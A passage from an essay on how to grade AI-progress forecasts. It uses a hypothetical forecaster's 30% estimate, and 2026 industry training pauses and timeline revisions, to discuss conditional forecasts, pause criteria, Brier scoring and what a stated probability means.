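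The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors' own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the plot, was only 17% of the prediction. Part of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's start. By August, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, but they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so faster progress doesn't fully explain the rise from 65%. In November, they took METR's report to mean that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the story.

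This kind of grade is useful for revising a forecast. If the story's events are unfolding at three-quarters of its pace, you can stretch the remaining timeline to match, as the authors do. But the grade doesn't measure how good the forecast was when it was published, because a pace of 75% could be an excellent or a poor result, depending on how likely the forecaster thought delays were. A probability for each main prediction would have let a grader tell which it was.

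### When people decide to slow down

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

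How much a pause affects a milestone's chance depends on how long it lasts and how many companies join it. Suppose M has a 30% chance of being passed in the 37 months from Ana's forecast date to the deadline, spread evenly over them. If every laboratory stopped for two weeks and made no progress in that time, the chance would fall only to 29.7%. A one-year stop would lower it to about 21%. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers can keep planning during a pause and may catch up afterwards.

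Ana can deal with this in either of two ways. Suppose she thinks that there is a 25% probability of a long pause, and that a pass has a 12% probability if there is one and a 36% probability if there isn't. Her unconditional forecast is

0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.30

Ana's forecast conditional on no long pause is 36%. If the laboratories do pause for long, the grader voids that forecast but still scores the unconditional one, because Ana has already allowed for a pause in it. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a system that passes M by 2029 needs the unconditional 30%, while someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause would find the two conditional forecasts, 36% and 12%, more useful.

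Conditions also need criteria. If "as fast as is technically feasible" rules out every voluntary delay, OpenAI's pauses have already broken the condition, and a grader would have to void every forecast that depends on it. Lifland and colleagues' November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is looser, but people could argue about whether a slowdown was substantial, and a forecaster who was doing badly would have a motive to say it was. A better condition might be that no government order or public agreement stops the three largest AI companies from training new models for more than 90 days in total.

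There is a less obvious difficulty. Laboratories and governments are more likely to stop when AI is advancing quickly, so the cases without a pause will tend to be the ones with slow progress. Suppose Ana thinks fast and slow progress equally likely. Without a pause, a pass has a 60% probability if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The probability of a pause is 60% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. If nobody were able to pause, she should expect a pass with probability

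0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

But learning that nobody *did* pause would be evidence that progress was slow. It would lower her probability of fast progress from 50% to 31%, and her probability of a pass would then be about 25%. A platform that voids forecasts when a pause happens rewards her for saying 25%. The AI Futures forecasters seem to want the 35%, since they are asking how fast AI could go. No outcome can directly test that number, because in many of the fast cases somebody will have paused development.

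### "The chance changed"

Suppose Ana said 30%, the laboratories paused, and no system passed. She might say the chance really was 30% on 1 December 2026 and the pause lowered it afterwards. She could be right, but a forecaster who said 60% could defend that number in the same way, so the excuse seems to work for any forecast.

The pause by itself neither excuses Ana nor counts against her, because the chance on the forecast date already takes possible later changes into account, as in Lewis's labyrinth. If a pause was possible in December 2026, the 30% included that possibility. Ana may still have misjudged how likely a pause was on that date or what difference it would make, and those judgments are what matter.

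A grader can check some of this if Ana stated the parts of her forecast in advance. Suppose she gave a long pause a 25% probability and Ben gave it 5%. If the pause happens, they score 0.56 and 0.90 on that question, and Ben can't blame the pause for a bad forecast of M without admitting that he didn't expect it.

The excuse also becomes less credible the more often someone uses it. Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones an 80% probability each, five fail to arrive on time, and each failure has its own explanation. If the events were independent, the probability of five or more failures would be only about 3%, and the 80% should already have allowed for delays. If a single pause caused all five failures, the record is much weaker evidence against the forecaster, because correlated questions make any track record hard to interpret.

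Sometimes a forecast changes only because people have learned more, while the chance itself stays the same. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability to a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. By 10 November he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Part of that report concerned unreleased Anthropic models, and The Indian Express reports that the company had finished training the first of them in July. So one of the facts behind the revision was already true when Kokotajlo made his August forecast, but the public didn't know it, as with the secret laboratory in Ana's example.

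In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of the report must have made a mistake earlier. He points out that people inside the companies had long been saying that progress was speeding up. His criticism is fair if the public evidence in August already supported an earlier date, but outsiders shouldn't be criticised merely for not knowing about the unreleased models.

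Other forecasters have also revised their dates in the same direction at around the same time. Everyone in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) who revised their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier, whereas nearly all the revisions in 2025 were to later dates. Shared news could explain this even if no one made a mistake. But a forecaster who says the chance changed should be able to name an event after the forecast date that changed it, such as a pause or new funding, and not just a new report about old facts.

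### Ana's forecast in three versions

Ana should define the event, E, before she rewrites her probability. E occurs if, by the end of 31 December 2029 (UTC), a single AI system reaches the pass mark on test M under the rules in force on 1 December 2026. She should also say who settles disputes and that the forecast is unconditional, so it allows for pauses. She can then state her 30% as a credence, a claim about evidence or a claim about chance.

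| Version | Ana's wording on 1 December 2026 | What could count against it, apart from a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | "I am 30% confident of E." | She was betting that day as if E were 10% likely |
| Evidence | "The sources listed below, all published by today, support a 30% probability of E." | She misread a source, or her reasoning has a gap |
| Chance | "Given everything about the laboratories today, known or unknown, the chance of E is 30%." | Someone discovers an important fact about that day |

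All three get the same Brier score, so a grader can ignore the difference in wording when ranking Ana against Ben, but not when saying what Ana got wrong.

If Ana states her forecast as a credence, the grader can do little except score it and compare it with what she said and did elsewhere. Bets at other odds would suggest she wasn't sincere. A sincere report can still be careless, so a reader would want to see her record before relying on it.

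With the evidence version, the grader can start work immediately. In January 2027, the grader could give five other forecasters Ana's list of sources, but not her number, and ask each for a probability. If all five gave probabilities between 50% and 60%, Ana would have to explain why hers was so much lower. The five might share a mistake, and their agreement wouldn't prove that the sources support any exact figure. But the grader could find a misread graph or a missing step before 2029.

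With the chance version, the grader must also consider facts that were hidden on the forecast date. If a journalist reveals in 2028 that a laboratory already had a finished system on that date, Ana's 30% was probably much too low, whatever the outcome. If the journalist finds that every laboratory had secretly given up on M, her 30% was probably too high. From either discovery, the grader can tell the direction of her error but not its size. Without such a discovery, the grader has only the outcome, as with the other two versions.
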